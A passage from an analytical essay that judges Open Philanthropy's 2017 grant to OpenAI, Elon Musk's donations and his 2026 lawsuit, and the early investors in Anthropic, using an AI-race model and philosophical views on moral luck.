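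Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week. He planned to push for alignment research where promising work existed, close study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. These aims concerned what OpenAI studied more than how fast it moved. Open Philanthropy mentioned no veto, no condition on the later payments, and no arrangement for keeping the seat after the three years. The two sides may have agreed on more in private, but a reader in 2017 could see that Karnofsky's influence would depend mainly on persuading people.

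It would also depend on how much OpenAI needed him. Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to supply too much of an organisation's budget, but was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. A lab with plenty of other money, however, has less reason to listen to any one donor. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was around $32 million. One year's instalment of the grant would still have covered nearly a third of that. The other money was also less secure than it looked, because Musk stopped his regular gifts about two months after the grant was announced. A careful donor would have asked Musk about his plans, and the public record does not show whether Open Philanthropy did.

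Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to help outside OpenAI as well. It thought that if a leading lab took safety seriously, the subject would gain legitimacy, and talented researchers who wanted to work on it would have better careers. It also expected Karnofsky to learn how the field worked and get to know its best people. Critics later counted the same boost to recruitment as a harm, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss that possible harm.

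Open Philanthropy based its case for the size of the grant on timing. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also admitted that it found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and preferred to be close to OpenAI so it could react to whatever happened.

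Some invented numbers show how this argument works. Suppose there was a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades, a figure Karnofsky had found reasonable in 2011, and an even chance that OpenAI would then be central. OpenAI would be central in 5% of possible futures. Suppose also that in those futures the board seat had a 10% chance of preventing a serious mistake, while the money and the endorsement had a 2% chance of causing one. The grant would then reduce the chance of a serious mistake by 5% × 8%, or 0.4 percentage points. At $30 million, the grant would be worth its price to anyone willing to pay $7.5 billion to be certain of preventing such a mistake, and $7.5 billion is a low price if the mistake could kill millions of people.

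If the seat had only a 3% chance of preventing a mistake and the money a 5% chance of causing one, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's importance makes the grant matter more in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether the grant does good or harm. ChatGPT's success raised the chance that OpenAI would be central from 5% to something much higher, so Open Philanthropy was right about an unlikely possibility, but that doesn't show whether Karnofsky's seat did more good than the money did harm.

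### The reservation about openness

Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI at the start. OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought could either reduce the danger or increase it, for example if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure. It added that OpenAI had since published material closer to the second possibility, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It listed only three sources, which were two of OpenAI's statements about itself and *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander's essay against OpenAI's plan.

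Open Philanthropy had read one of the best-known objections, pointed its readers to it, and answered it. Its answer was reasonable, and OpenAI's shift to publishing less soon afterward supported it.

But Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant do not discuss whether a stronger OpenAI would make other labs hurry. Critics now press that charge hardest, and a mathematical model of such a race had existed since 2013. Karnofsky knew the general idea, because he had agreed with Tallinn in 2011 that competition would create pressure to hand control to machines. Open Philanthropy warned that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on the size of the grant, and it may have considered the race in private. The experiment about the driver and the pile of leaves suggests that the omission should not count as proof of carelessness. Still, Open Philanthropy has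 no published answer from the time to its critics' main charge.

### The ties to OpenAI's staff

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers matter more to the decision than the housemates, who get most of the attention. Open Philanthropy said that it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. In hindsight they were right, but a funder that relies on a grantee's employees to judge the grantee gives up one of its main checks. Open Philanthropy also consulted other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups, but did not name them or report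 their views.

These ties also had advantages. Karnofsky could learn things from Amodei and Christiano that OpenAI's leaders might not tell a donor, and Open Philanthropy counted the informal relationships as a reason to expect productive communication. Nothing disclosed suggests that Karnofsky stood to make money from the grant. The danger was that he would find it hard to refuse people he liked, or to believe that their lab could do harm.

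Disclosing personal ties lets readers discount a recommendation, but it doesn't improve the recommendation. A court reviewing a company director's decision would ask whether someone without such ties had approved it. Open Philanthropy did not say who made the final decision on the $30 million grant, or whether anyone had argued against it. Paying an outsider to write the strongest case for refusing would have cost a tiny fraction of that amount.

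### Objections from 2017 and objections from later

Ben Hoffman published his objections within weeks of the grant. Stephen Fowler criticised it seven years later, after OpenAI had become the most famous AI company. He argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety, and that anyone should have expected this because organisations rarely turn down great profits or power. He also argued that people who suffer no consequences for bad decisions have no stake in making good ones, and concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant should lose any say in decisions about AI safety.

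Fowler's critics replied that Open Philanthropy had not made the grant to speed OpenAI up. He accepted this but said his complaints were different. He argued that Karnofsky's board seat had done little for OpenAI's governance, since the board had failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and that the partnership had helped OpenAI look safe and had probably led people to work there. By his rough estimate, the $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) for about ten years.

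His argument mixes things that a donor could have known with things that nobody could.

| Objection | Available in March 2017? | Open Philanthropy's published answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI openly could help careless teams | Yes, in the essay it cited | It agreed that this was possible and said OpenAI had shifted |
| A strong new lab could make its rivals hurry | Yes, in theory | None |
| Some of the advisers worked for OpenAI | Yes | It disclosed the fact |
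| The money could do more elsewhere | Yes | It accepted long odds for a large impact |
| One director cannot hold a lab to its promises | Yes, as a doubt | None |
| OpenAI would need billions from investors | Only as a guess | None |
| The board would dismiss Altman, and he would return | No | None possible |
| A chatbot would set off a commercial boom | No | None possible |

The board's failure to remove Altman is weaker evidence against the 2017 decision than Fowler suggests. One of Fowler's critics pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, bettors on prediction markets thought it plausible that he would stay out. If he had, people who wanted him gone would be calling the board's power a great success. The outcome depended on the staff, the investors and several days of bargaining, and Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier. Someone who thinks the episode proves the 2017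 decision foolish should be able to explain why the same decision would have been wise if the directors had succeeded in removing Altman.

Fowler's point about incentives holds up better. A defender replied that warnings about companies did not apply to OpenAI because it was a non-profit in 2017. But a non-profit can grow very rich and powerful, and the law only stops it from paying out its profits to owners. Fowler later argued more carefully that donors should be especially sceptical of a promise when breaking it could one day be hugely profitable and nobody has much power to enforce it. Anyone could have applied that test to OpenAI in 2017. In its account, Open Philanthropy wrote a good deal about how closely its values matched those of OpenAI's leaders, but nothing about what would happen if those leaders changed their minds.

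He goes too far when he treats the outcome as obvious. If it had been, more people should have said so at the time, and even Hoffman gave a different main reason for worrying. The silence is partly excusable because newcomers to a small field often assume that experienced people have reasons they can't share. One person in the argument over Fowler's proposal suggested a better way to judge leaders after a bad result, by how they treated people who disagreed with them. Open Philanthropy does fairly well by that measure, since it sent its own readers to a hostile essay.

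### Musk's gifts and the counterweight to Google

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. According to Courthouse News, this included payments of $5 million a quarter for about a year and the cost of office space in San Francisco. OpenAI spent much of the money on computing power. His direct gifts stopped in 2017, but his support continued in some form until 2020, so he decided to give money several times, with more information each time.

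At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports his account that Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on "an open-source nonprofit". This is only Musk's side of the conversation, told to a jury he wanted to convince. But the emails from 2015 and 2016 also show that he wanted to beat Google and feared DeepMind, so the motive is probably genuine.

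A counterweight to Google is also a competitor, so Musk can't say that he failed to foresee a race, but he can say that a race was better than leaving Google without a rival. In the 2013 model of the race, two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If Musk thought that Google alone was more likely than that to cause a disaster, then by his estimate a rival would make the world safer, even if it started a race. The model gives a lone team no reason to cut corners, so his argument required another reason to expect Google to be careless, and that reason was Page's attitude.

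That reasoning has a gap, because the people building AI at Google were largely DeepMind's, and Demis Hassabis and his colleagues had worried about the danger for years and asked for an ethics board when they sold the company. Musk needed to know how much Page's opinions would affect what DeepMind did, and as a former shareholder he could find out more easily than most. The clearest surviving evidence of his inquiry is the brief answer he accepted to Hassabis's warning in January 2016.

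Musk's money may have been the easiest of his contributions to replace. He testified that he recruited Ilya Sutskever, after which Page refused to speak to him again, and that he was the only founder who could get Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to answer the phone. If that is true, another donor could have given as much money without giving OpenAI the same start. Musk would then deserve more credit for OpenAI and bear more responsibility for any effect it has had on the AI race.

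Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's damages expert in the lawsuit traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Tracing money through accounts is different from estimating what would have happened without it, but Musk can hardly credit his gifts with that much of the company's growth and also argue that they had no effect on the speed of AI.

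### Control, departure and the for-profit arm

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted to be chief executive and have majority control. The others refused. Early in 2018 he proposed either a majority stake for himself or a merger with Tesla. After they turned that down too, he left the board. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars the same year.

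Altman told the court that OpenAI began partly because its founders did not think any one person should control powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's request for control fits badly with his fear of AI in Google's hands. He may have trusted himself more than he trusted Page or Altman, as most people would in his place, but self-interest easily produces that kind of belief. A careful donor would have asked for safeguards that also limited his own power.

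Musk's withdrawal probably helped bring about the arrangement he later sued over. OpenAI raised less than it wanted in 2018, and a lab that can't get enough gifts has to sell shares or shrink. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and left the company in a very difficult place. Altman had an interest in saying so, and Musk had no duty to keep giving, since by his own account he had begun to lose confidence in the leaders. But someone who judges Musk's effect on OpenAI by his gifts should also consider what happened when he stopped giving.

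Musk's later conduct is harder to reconcile with his explanation. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is a for-profit. In Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* he gives a different reason, that founders may choose either form but may not turn a non-profit into a for-profit. This complaint about broken promises would be just as strong if OpenAI's product were not AI. People who quote Musk on the danger of commercial AI are relying on a different argument from people who defend his lawsuit, and his founding of xAI undermines only the first.

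### What the jury decided

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 but later dropped that case. He brought a new one in federal court in August and added Microsoft as a defendant. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (unfairly profiting from it), and accused Microsoft of helping them.

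After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. That question came first on the verdict form, and the jurors had to stop if they answered yes, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether any binding promise existed. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision herself, and she accepted the jury's finding. She said there was substantial evidence for it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

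A statute of limitations gives people a fixed time to sue. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), that time started when Musk knew, or reasonably should have known, about OpenAI's turn towards profit. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that his three claims were too late if he should have known before August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 respectively.

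| Year | What happened | How it bears on when Musk should have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The founders discuss a for-profit arm; Musk's direct gifts stop | OpenAI said that he knew and wanted control of it |
| 2018 | Musk leaves the board; his office receives a term sheet for the for-profit arm | The two sides disputed how much of it he read |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates the for-profit arm; Microsoft invests | OpenAI said that the change was public |
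| 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence; Musk's support ends | Musk called the licence "the opposite of 'open'" |
| 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | Musk said that the breach was complete only then |

Musk argued that the 2023 deal removed the limits on investors' profits, and that before then there had been no breach, or at least none he knew of. Before the trial, the judge had twice refused to dismiss the case on timing because this was a genuine dispute of fact. Musk's own testimony did little to help him. He said he was enthusiastic about OpenAI at first, then "a little uncertain", and finally believed that its leaders were looting it (Michigan Public, 2026). His money manager, Jared Birchall, had read the 2018 term sheet and thought it unrealistic for a for-profit to ask for donations, but said he had not discussed it with Musk.

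A person who is a little uncertain has a reason to check. Even Gideon Rosen, who excuses most ignorance, would blame someone who realised that he ought to look into something and chose not to. The law is stricter than Rosen, because it can treat a donor as knowing what he would have learned by asking his own staff.

The verdict concerns what Musk should have noticed by 2021, though, and doesn't directly bear on what he should have foreseen in 2015. When he made his first gifts, Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than huge computing clusters, and a donor could reasonably believe that a non-profit would be able to afford the work. By 2017 Musk himself thought that it could not. His later support is harder to defend, since he kept helping OpenAI after he had reason to think that it would have to change.

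A court could have decided the unanswered question either way. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the $38 million came "with no strings attached", which would leave Musk with no trust to enforce. Musk's lawyers had a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. If a court had found a breach, much of the blame for the change would have shifted from the donor to the people who made the promise. If it had found no binding promise, a critic could ask why a donor who cared so much about the non-profit form had not put the condition in writing. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that relying on private individuals is a poor way to enforce the rules that govern non-profits.

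Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided, and a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator, who is trying to settle all the claims together. Headlines that summer about an appeal to the Ninth Circuit refer to xAI's separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI. If Musk does appeal, the judges will probably consider only the timing, so even a win might just send the main question back for another trial.

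### Judging the grant

Open Philanthropy reasoned well about influence and openness and set out in advance the questions it would use to judge the partnership. It disclosed its conflicts of interest but did little to correct for them. Rosebury would weigh this against the stakes, which called for a great deal of inquiry. He would probably find the decision defensible, but would fault it if nobody had seriously examined how a stronger OpenAI would affect its rivals. His verdict would be the same if OpenAI had run out of money in 2019 and been forgotten.

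The case against the grant is not much easier to prove if results count toward blame. Otsuka and Moore would let a bad result increase the blame for any fault in making the grant, but only if the grant contributed to that result, and nobody knows whether it sped OpenAI up or slowed it down. Zimmerman would say that Open Philanthropy may be responsible for more, but is not more blameworthy. He would also need to know the grant's effect to say how much more it is responsible for.

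Nagel and Williams would look at whether the project worked. Open Philanthropy wanted lasting influence over a leading lab's safety and governance. OpenAI did become a leading lab, but Karnofsky left its board in 2021. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, Tasha McCauley and the former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, lost their seats when he returned days later. In Williams's terms the failure was mostly intrinsic, because it came from how power worked inside the lab Open Philanthropy had chosen. On this view, the attempt to buy influence looks unjustified so far, even if a careful person could have made it. There is very little public evidence about Karnofsky's work on the board, so the verdict could soften if minutes or letters from 2017 to 2021 revealed that he had changed something important.

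### Judging Musk

Musk's fear was sincere as far as anyone can tell, and he had a real argument for a second lab. It is harder to judge how carefully he inquired, because the surviving emails are only part of what he read and said. Rosebury would fault him on that evidence for accepting OpenAI's own answer to Hassabis, and more seriously for seeking control in 2017. Rosebury would not judge Musk any better because ChatGPT succeeded, or any worse because he was no longer at OpenAI when it appeared.

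Someone who thinks results can make a fault worse has a stronger case against Musk than against Open Philanthropy, because there is less doubt that Musk made a difference. He was there at the start, recruited the chief scientist, and by his own testimony OpenAI would not exist without him. A defender can still argue that the size of the boom that followed was a freakish result in Moore's sense, but that argument doesn't apply to the rivalry with Google, which Musk wanted.

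Nagel's view would lead to a mixed judgment of Musk. He set out to create a counterweight to Google, and OpenAI became one, though its effect on safety is still disputed. He also wanted an open non-profit, and by his own account he failed to get it. Whether he was unlucky in his partners or should have foreseen the failure depends on what Altman and Brockman promised him, which no court has decided.

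Musk's decision to found xAI in 2023 needs to be judged separately, and it is easier to judge. By then he had watched a lab founded for safety turn commercial and seen how quickly ChatGPT drew other companies into the market. He may have thought the world needed another counterweight, this time to OpenAI. But he could no longer argue, as he could have in 2015, that the need for money was hard to predict and the race was still mostly a theory.

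## Anthropic's first two rounds: the investors and one who declined

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, while Jaan Tallinn invested. Both men feared advanced AI and knew the field well. In 2025 they compared their reasons in a public discussion on LessWrong, where Tallinn also defended his investment in detail. Their disagreement helps to show what a reasonable person could have decided, which is hard to tell from the investors alone.

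### What the investors bought

Anthropic did not disclose its valuation when it announced its Series A on 28 May 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) and CzechCrunch both put it at $623 million, but it is unclear whether that includes the $124 million the investors had just paid. They bought about a fifth of the company if it does and a sixth if it doesn't. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) gives a price of $2.5656 for each of 48.6 million Series A shares, or $124.7 million in total, which is almost exactly a fifth of $623 million. Buyers in an early round often take about a fifth of a company, so the $623 million most likely includes the new money. Anthropic would then have been worth about $500 million before the investment.

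Sources also disagree about whether Dustin Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy bought the shares. Anthropic listed Moskovitz under his own name at the time, whereas the account naming Open Philanthropy appeared five years later. The two are easy to confuse because Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member. Anthropic's list is the better evidence, so Moskovitz probably invested personally and is responsible for the investment as a private investor.

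Holden Karnofsky reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky had been engaged to Daniela Amodei in 2017, and by 2021 she was Anthropic's president. He later went to work there, as Fortune (2025) reported. If Moskovitz relied on his advice, he had the same problem that Open Philanthropy had with its grant to OpenAI, in that his adviser had a close tie to the lab. Moskovitz may also have asked people with no such tie, but there is no public record of it.

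Another early backer did not become known until 2026. Proto Thema's *Βασικός επενδυτής στο ξεκίνημα της Anthropic ήταν ο Ντέμης Χασάμπης* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had put his own money into Anthropic as an angel investor when the company was young. The Greek headline calls him a key investor, but nobody has published the amount or the date. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* treated the news as a sign of how few people lead the industry. Hassabis had warned Elon Musk in 2016 that OpenAI's plans might make the world more dangerous. If he later invested in Anthropic, he must have thought it worth supporting even though he understood the danger, but it is hard to put much weight on that without knowing his reasons.

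The Series B followed in April 2022 and raised $580 million. Notice.co lists the share price as $11.2261, 4.4 times the price eleven months earlier. Anthropic then had around 40 employees, so the round came to $14.5 million per employee, and most of the money was plainly not for salaries. Anthropic said it would help build "large-scale experimental infrastructure", and Dario Amodei spoke of exploring "the predictable scaling properties" of machine learning. About $500 million came from FTX, which received non-voting shares.

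### What an investor could know by 2021

Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, ten years after his first investment in DeepMind. By then, much that had been theory in 2011 had happened, so the same standard of reasonable inquiry required more of him the second time.

| What an investor would want to know | DeepMind, 2011 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lab founded out of caution stay independent? | Nobody had tried on this scale | DeepMind had sold itself to Google, and OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money |
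| Does a new lab calm the existing one? | No example | OpenAI and DeepMind had become rivals |
| Does more computing power buy more capable AI? | Few researchers expected it | Anthropic's founders had measured the relationship |
| How do the founders behave under pressure? | Little to go on | They had just spent several years at OpenAI |

Tallinn knew the case in the first row better than most people because he had helped negotiate the ethics board that came to nothing after the sale to Google.

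The third row matters most for the charge of speeding up the race. In January 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). GPT-3 then applied the idea with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Investors in 2021 were funding people who knew roughly how much more capable a model each extra dollar would buy, whereas investors in 2011 had funded talented people who might find something. Anthropic listed the scaling research among its team's past work and said that the Series A would pay for "computationally-intensive research". It also said that it expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term" and meant to deploy its systems eventually, so the later move into products should not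 have surprised anyone who had read the announcement.

The last row was the easiest to investigate. Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the best available chips at once, when people called a model large if it used a few dozen. Some colleagues argued for scaling more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build bigger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe. Hao published this years later, but in 2021 an investor could have learned it by calling a few people who had stayed at OpenAI. It suggests that Amodei took the danger seriously and thought the way to deal with it was to build powerful models first. That should have worried anyone hoping for a lab that would slow the others down.

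Two facts about the situation in 2021 count in the investors' favour, though. The founders made a sacrifice by leaving OpenAI over safety, which was better evidence of their sincerity than any mission statement could have been. The race had also already started, so one more lab may have added less to the danger than OpenAI did in 2015. In the 2013 model, if the race is fierce and nobody knows anyone's capability, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, but a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%.

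Anthropic's place in this sequence depends on how many labs were seriously competing in 2021. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all had large research groups, which might make Anthropic the fifth or sixth. But Hao found that Google's leaders did not commit to giant language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Facebook's leaders weren't interested. DeepMind did put more resources into such models after GPT-3. If only OpenAI and DeepMind count, Anthropic was the third team, and its entry adds 17 percentage points of danger in the model instead of three.

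### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn joined the 2025 discussion to correct a detail in an essay that had criticised Anthropic. The essay had listed him, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the initial investors, and Tallinn pointed out that FTX bought in later, when the company was well under way. He then turned to what he called the more important matter, that people often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him.

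He described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and offered three considerations for anyone who wanted to improve on it. The first was that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capital would have funded Anthropic from the start. The second was that he can give away more as his wealth grows, and the third was that his giving is needed more in worlds where AI moves fast.

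The last of these is an argument about hedging, and it is better than it may sound. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. Tallinn can put $10 million into an ordinary fund that grows to $15 million either way, or into an AI company that grows to $30 million if progress is fast and fails if it is slow. Both investments have an expected value of $15 million. But if one unit is the good that $1 million does when progress is slow, the fund yields an expected 30 units and the AI company 45, because the AI company pays out when the money does the most good.

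The example assumes that buying the shares doesn't make fast progress more likely, so the hedge works only if other investors would have supplied the money anyway. It also assumes that the investor can sell in time. When another participant asked about this, Tallinn conceded that his policy "does not work too well" in very short timelines, since he can't easily sell shares in a private company. Yet he thinks his giving matters most when progress is fastest. Even after Anthropic listed, he could not sell at once because early shareholders had agreed to wait several months, CzechCrunch reported.

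The claim about replacement needs more support than Tallinn gave it. He was sure that the founders could have raised as much without him, "perhaps even at a better valuation". But he also said that, as he understood them, they did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, then without him they might have looked for another sympathetic investor, or started smaller, before accepting a venture fund. He would also have a better claim to credit, because he may have let Anthropic spend its first years without shareholders pressing it to sell something.

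The later rounds fit both Hao's view that investors held back before ChatGPT and Tallinn's view that the founders were keeping them out. No venture firm led a round in Anthropic until Spark Capital did in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists that round and the larger ones that followed. Tallinn also compared Anthropic with other companies founded by people who left OpenAI, but the most famous of these, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024, raised their money after ChatGPT. FTX was willing to pay 4.4 times the Series A price in 2022, but this is not good evidence of demand either, since Bankman-Fried was spending other people's money.

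Tallinn's two excuses both depend on whether many investors in 2021 were eager to pay for very large models. If they were, they would have replaced his money and would also have been funding other competitors, so one more lab added little danger. If Hao is right that they were not, his money was harder to replace and the lab it paid for mattered more to the race, so he can't rely on either excuse.

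He agreed that an investment signals approval, and said this had given him pause at the time. He had talked it over on a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the people most pessimistic about AI. He did not say what they advised. He thought "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, but was unsure. When someone asked whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, he complained that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad "sucks", and said this keeps coming up in his grant-making too. A world in which he had declined to invest did not look obviously better to him, though he allowed that the difference might still appear.

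By the standards of the earlier discussion of foresight, this is a fairly good record of inquiry, because he consulted people likely to object and considered the main harm they would raise. But he wrote the account four years later, about a call that nobody has transcribed. Another participant in the discussion suggested that investors with doubts about an AI company publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining know what to watch for. Publishing such doubts in 2021 would have weakened the endorsement without reducing Anthropic's funding. It would also have given anyone judging the investment in 2026 a dated document, which they now lack.

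Tallinn added that worries about whether a start-up does more harm than good are extremely rare outside AI. He thinks venture capitalists tend to deny the danger mainly because they are so used to assuming that start-ups help the world. If so, the funds that might have replaced him would not have asked the question. Gideon Rosen would excuse their ignorance, but William FitzPatrick might not.

### Judging the policy and not the purchase

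Tallinn conceded that the usual criticism is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were settling the answer for everyone who reasons as they do. In a game against an exact copy of yourself, for example, each player may do better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Your copy will choose whatever you choose, so under functional decision theory you should not cheat. Under causal decision theory, the more traditional view, only the effects of your own act count, so you should cheat. Tallinn said he used the term "functional decision theory" loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him.

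The difference can be large for the Series A. Suppose five like-minded investors are considering the round. If one refuses, there is a 2% chance that nobody fills the gap. If all five refuse, the chance is 40%. In either case, an unfilled gap would delay the lab by six months. An investor who counts only their own act expects a refusal to delay the lab by 0.12 months. An investor who treats the choice as binding on all five expects a delay of 2.4 months, twenty times as long. Estimates between these two depend on how likely it is that one investor's refusal goes along with everyone else's.

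| Chance that the other four refuse if one does | Expected delay from refusing |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 4 days |
| 10% | About 11 days |
| 50% | About 38 days |
| 100% | About 73 days |

These figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is over the left-hand column. Tallinn noted that his policy matched what Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute did, and thought he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group of reasoners. Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal as an example of the theory, but Dai said he was very confused about how to apply such theories and relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guessed that people differ so much in their tolerance for risk, their ethics and their trust in others that any one person's choices correlate with those of only a tiny group, perhaps just copies of that person. Another participant thought such reasoning could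 at most affect other people who follow the theory.

Dai seems right about the Series A. Investors who have read the same books may all buy shares, but that does not mean one of them could have changed the others' minds by silently deciding not to. Even if Tallinn and Dai did belong to one group, they chose differently.

But the objection does not depend on the theory. Tallinn has faced this choice repeatedly, with DeepMind, both of Anthropic's rounds and other companies, so he can judge his policy by its total effects. These include its effects on founders. If they know that billionaires worried about AI will back a lab that promises caution, on the ground that someone else would fund it anyway, they have a reason to make the promise and less reason to prove it. Such effects are causal, so they count even under Dai's ordinary game theory. To answer this version of the criticism, Tallinn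 would have to show that his investments taken together have made labs more careful, and he has said only that he can't see that refusing would have been better.

### Why Wei Dai declined

Dai gave three reasons for declining. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he judged to increase the risk of a catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, meaning he would become biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said.

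Only the second depends on a forecast about Anthropic, and even that one is partly about his own involvement. If a venture fund had taken his place and the company had developed the same way, his refusal would still have kept him off the list of investors and helped him judge the company clearly. This makes his choice much easier to defend than Tallinn's, because he didn't need to know how many other investors were waiting. It also means he changed less. Someone who wanted above all to affect the outcome might have thought he cared too much about avoiding blame, and might have accepted some bias in exchange for influence.

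Tallinn's later statements give some evidence on the bias. He has kept calling for a pause in frontier training, which Anthropic did not support, and has described his own investment as "proliferation", so the shares have not silenced him. But nobody can know whether he would have been harsher without them. The participant who proposed publishing doubts also thought that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise it later, and a shareholder would find it hard to notice that change in himself.

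Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked him to set up a government institute for AI safety. Kornaraki (2026) reports in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* that the sale cost Hogarth at least $10 million by his own account, and that he thought a public official who regulates the industry should have no financial interest in it. Sunak later became an adviser to Anthropic.

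Three people saw the same conflict. Tallinn held his shares and kept talking, Hogarth held his until he had a public duty, and Dai never bought any. Their choices refute the defence that nobody in 2021 could have known what was wrong with investing. They do not prove that investing was unreasonable, since careful people who agree about the facts can still differ on how to weigh a bad signal against influence over the company. Dai declined at the time, but his explanation, like Tallinn's, dates from 2025, when he knew what Anthropic had become. Nobody has counted the people who declined because they thought the company would fail, and nobody quotes them now.

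### Bankman-Fried and the stolen money

Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic raises two separate questions: whether he was entitled to the money and whether the investment was a good one. A jury settled the first when it convicted him of fraud in 2023. FTX's customers had deposited money they expected to be able to withdraw at any time, and he put part of it into shares that nobody could sell quickly.

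The investment then did very well. The estate's sales in 2024 brought in about $1.3 billion, which went to people FTX owed. Fortune gives $884 million, which probably covers only the first of those sales. Lewis Kaplan, the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried, compared him with a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and then wants a lighter sentence for paying his victims back. The comparison also applies to an argument Bankman-Fried's admirers could make, that he found the customers one of the best investments of the decade.

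Most views on moral luck support the judge's view of the act itself. Rosebury would look at what Bankman-Fried knew. He knew the money was not his, and the price of Anthropic's shares in 2024 has no bearing on that. Zimmerman would say that Bankman-Fried is responsible for a smaller loss than he might have been, but is just as blameworthy. Those who let results affect blame have more difficulty. If Nagel is right that culpability in such cases is the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, a smaller loss should mean less blame. Otsuka thinks a gamble's outcome can add to a wrongdoer's blame, so he would have to explain why it could not also reduce it. A defender of moral luck can accept slightly less blame here, since the rest of the fraud did so much damage that the reduction would make little difference. But many people will feel that Bankman-Fried deserves no reduction, and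 that intuition is evidence against letting results affect blame.

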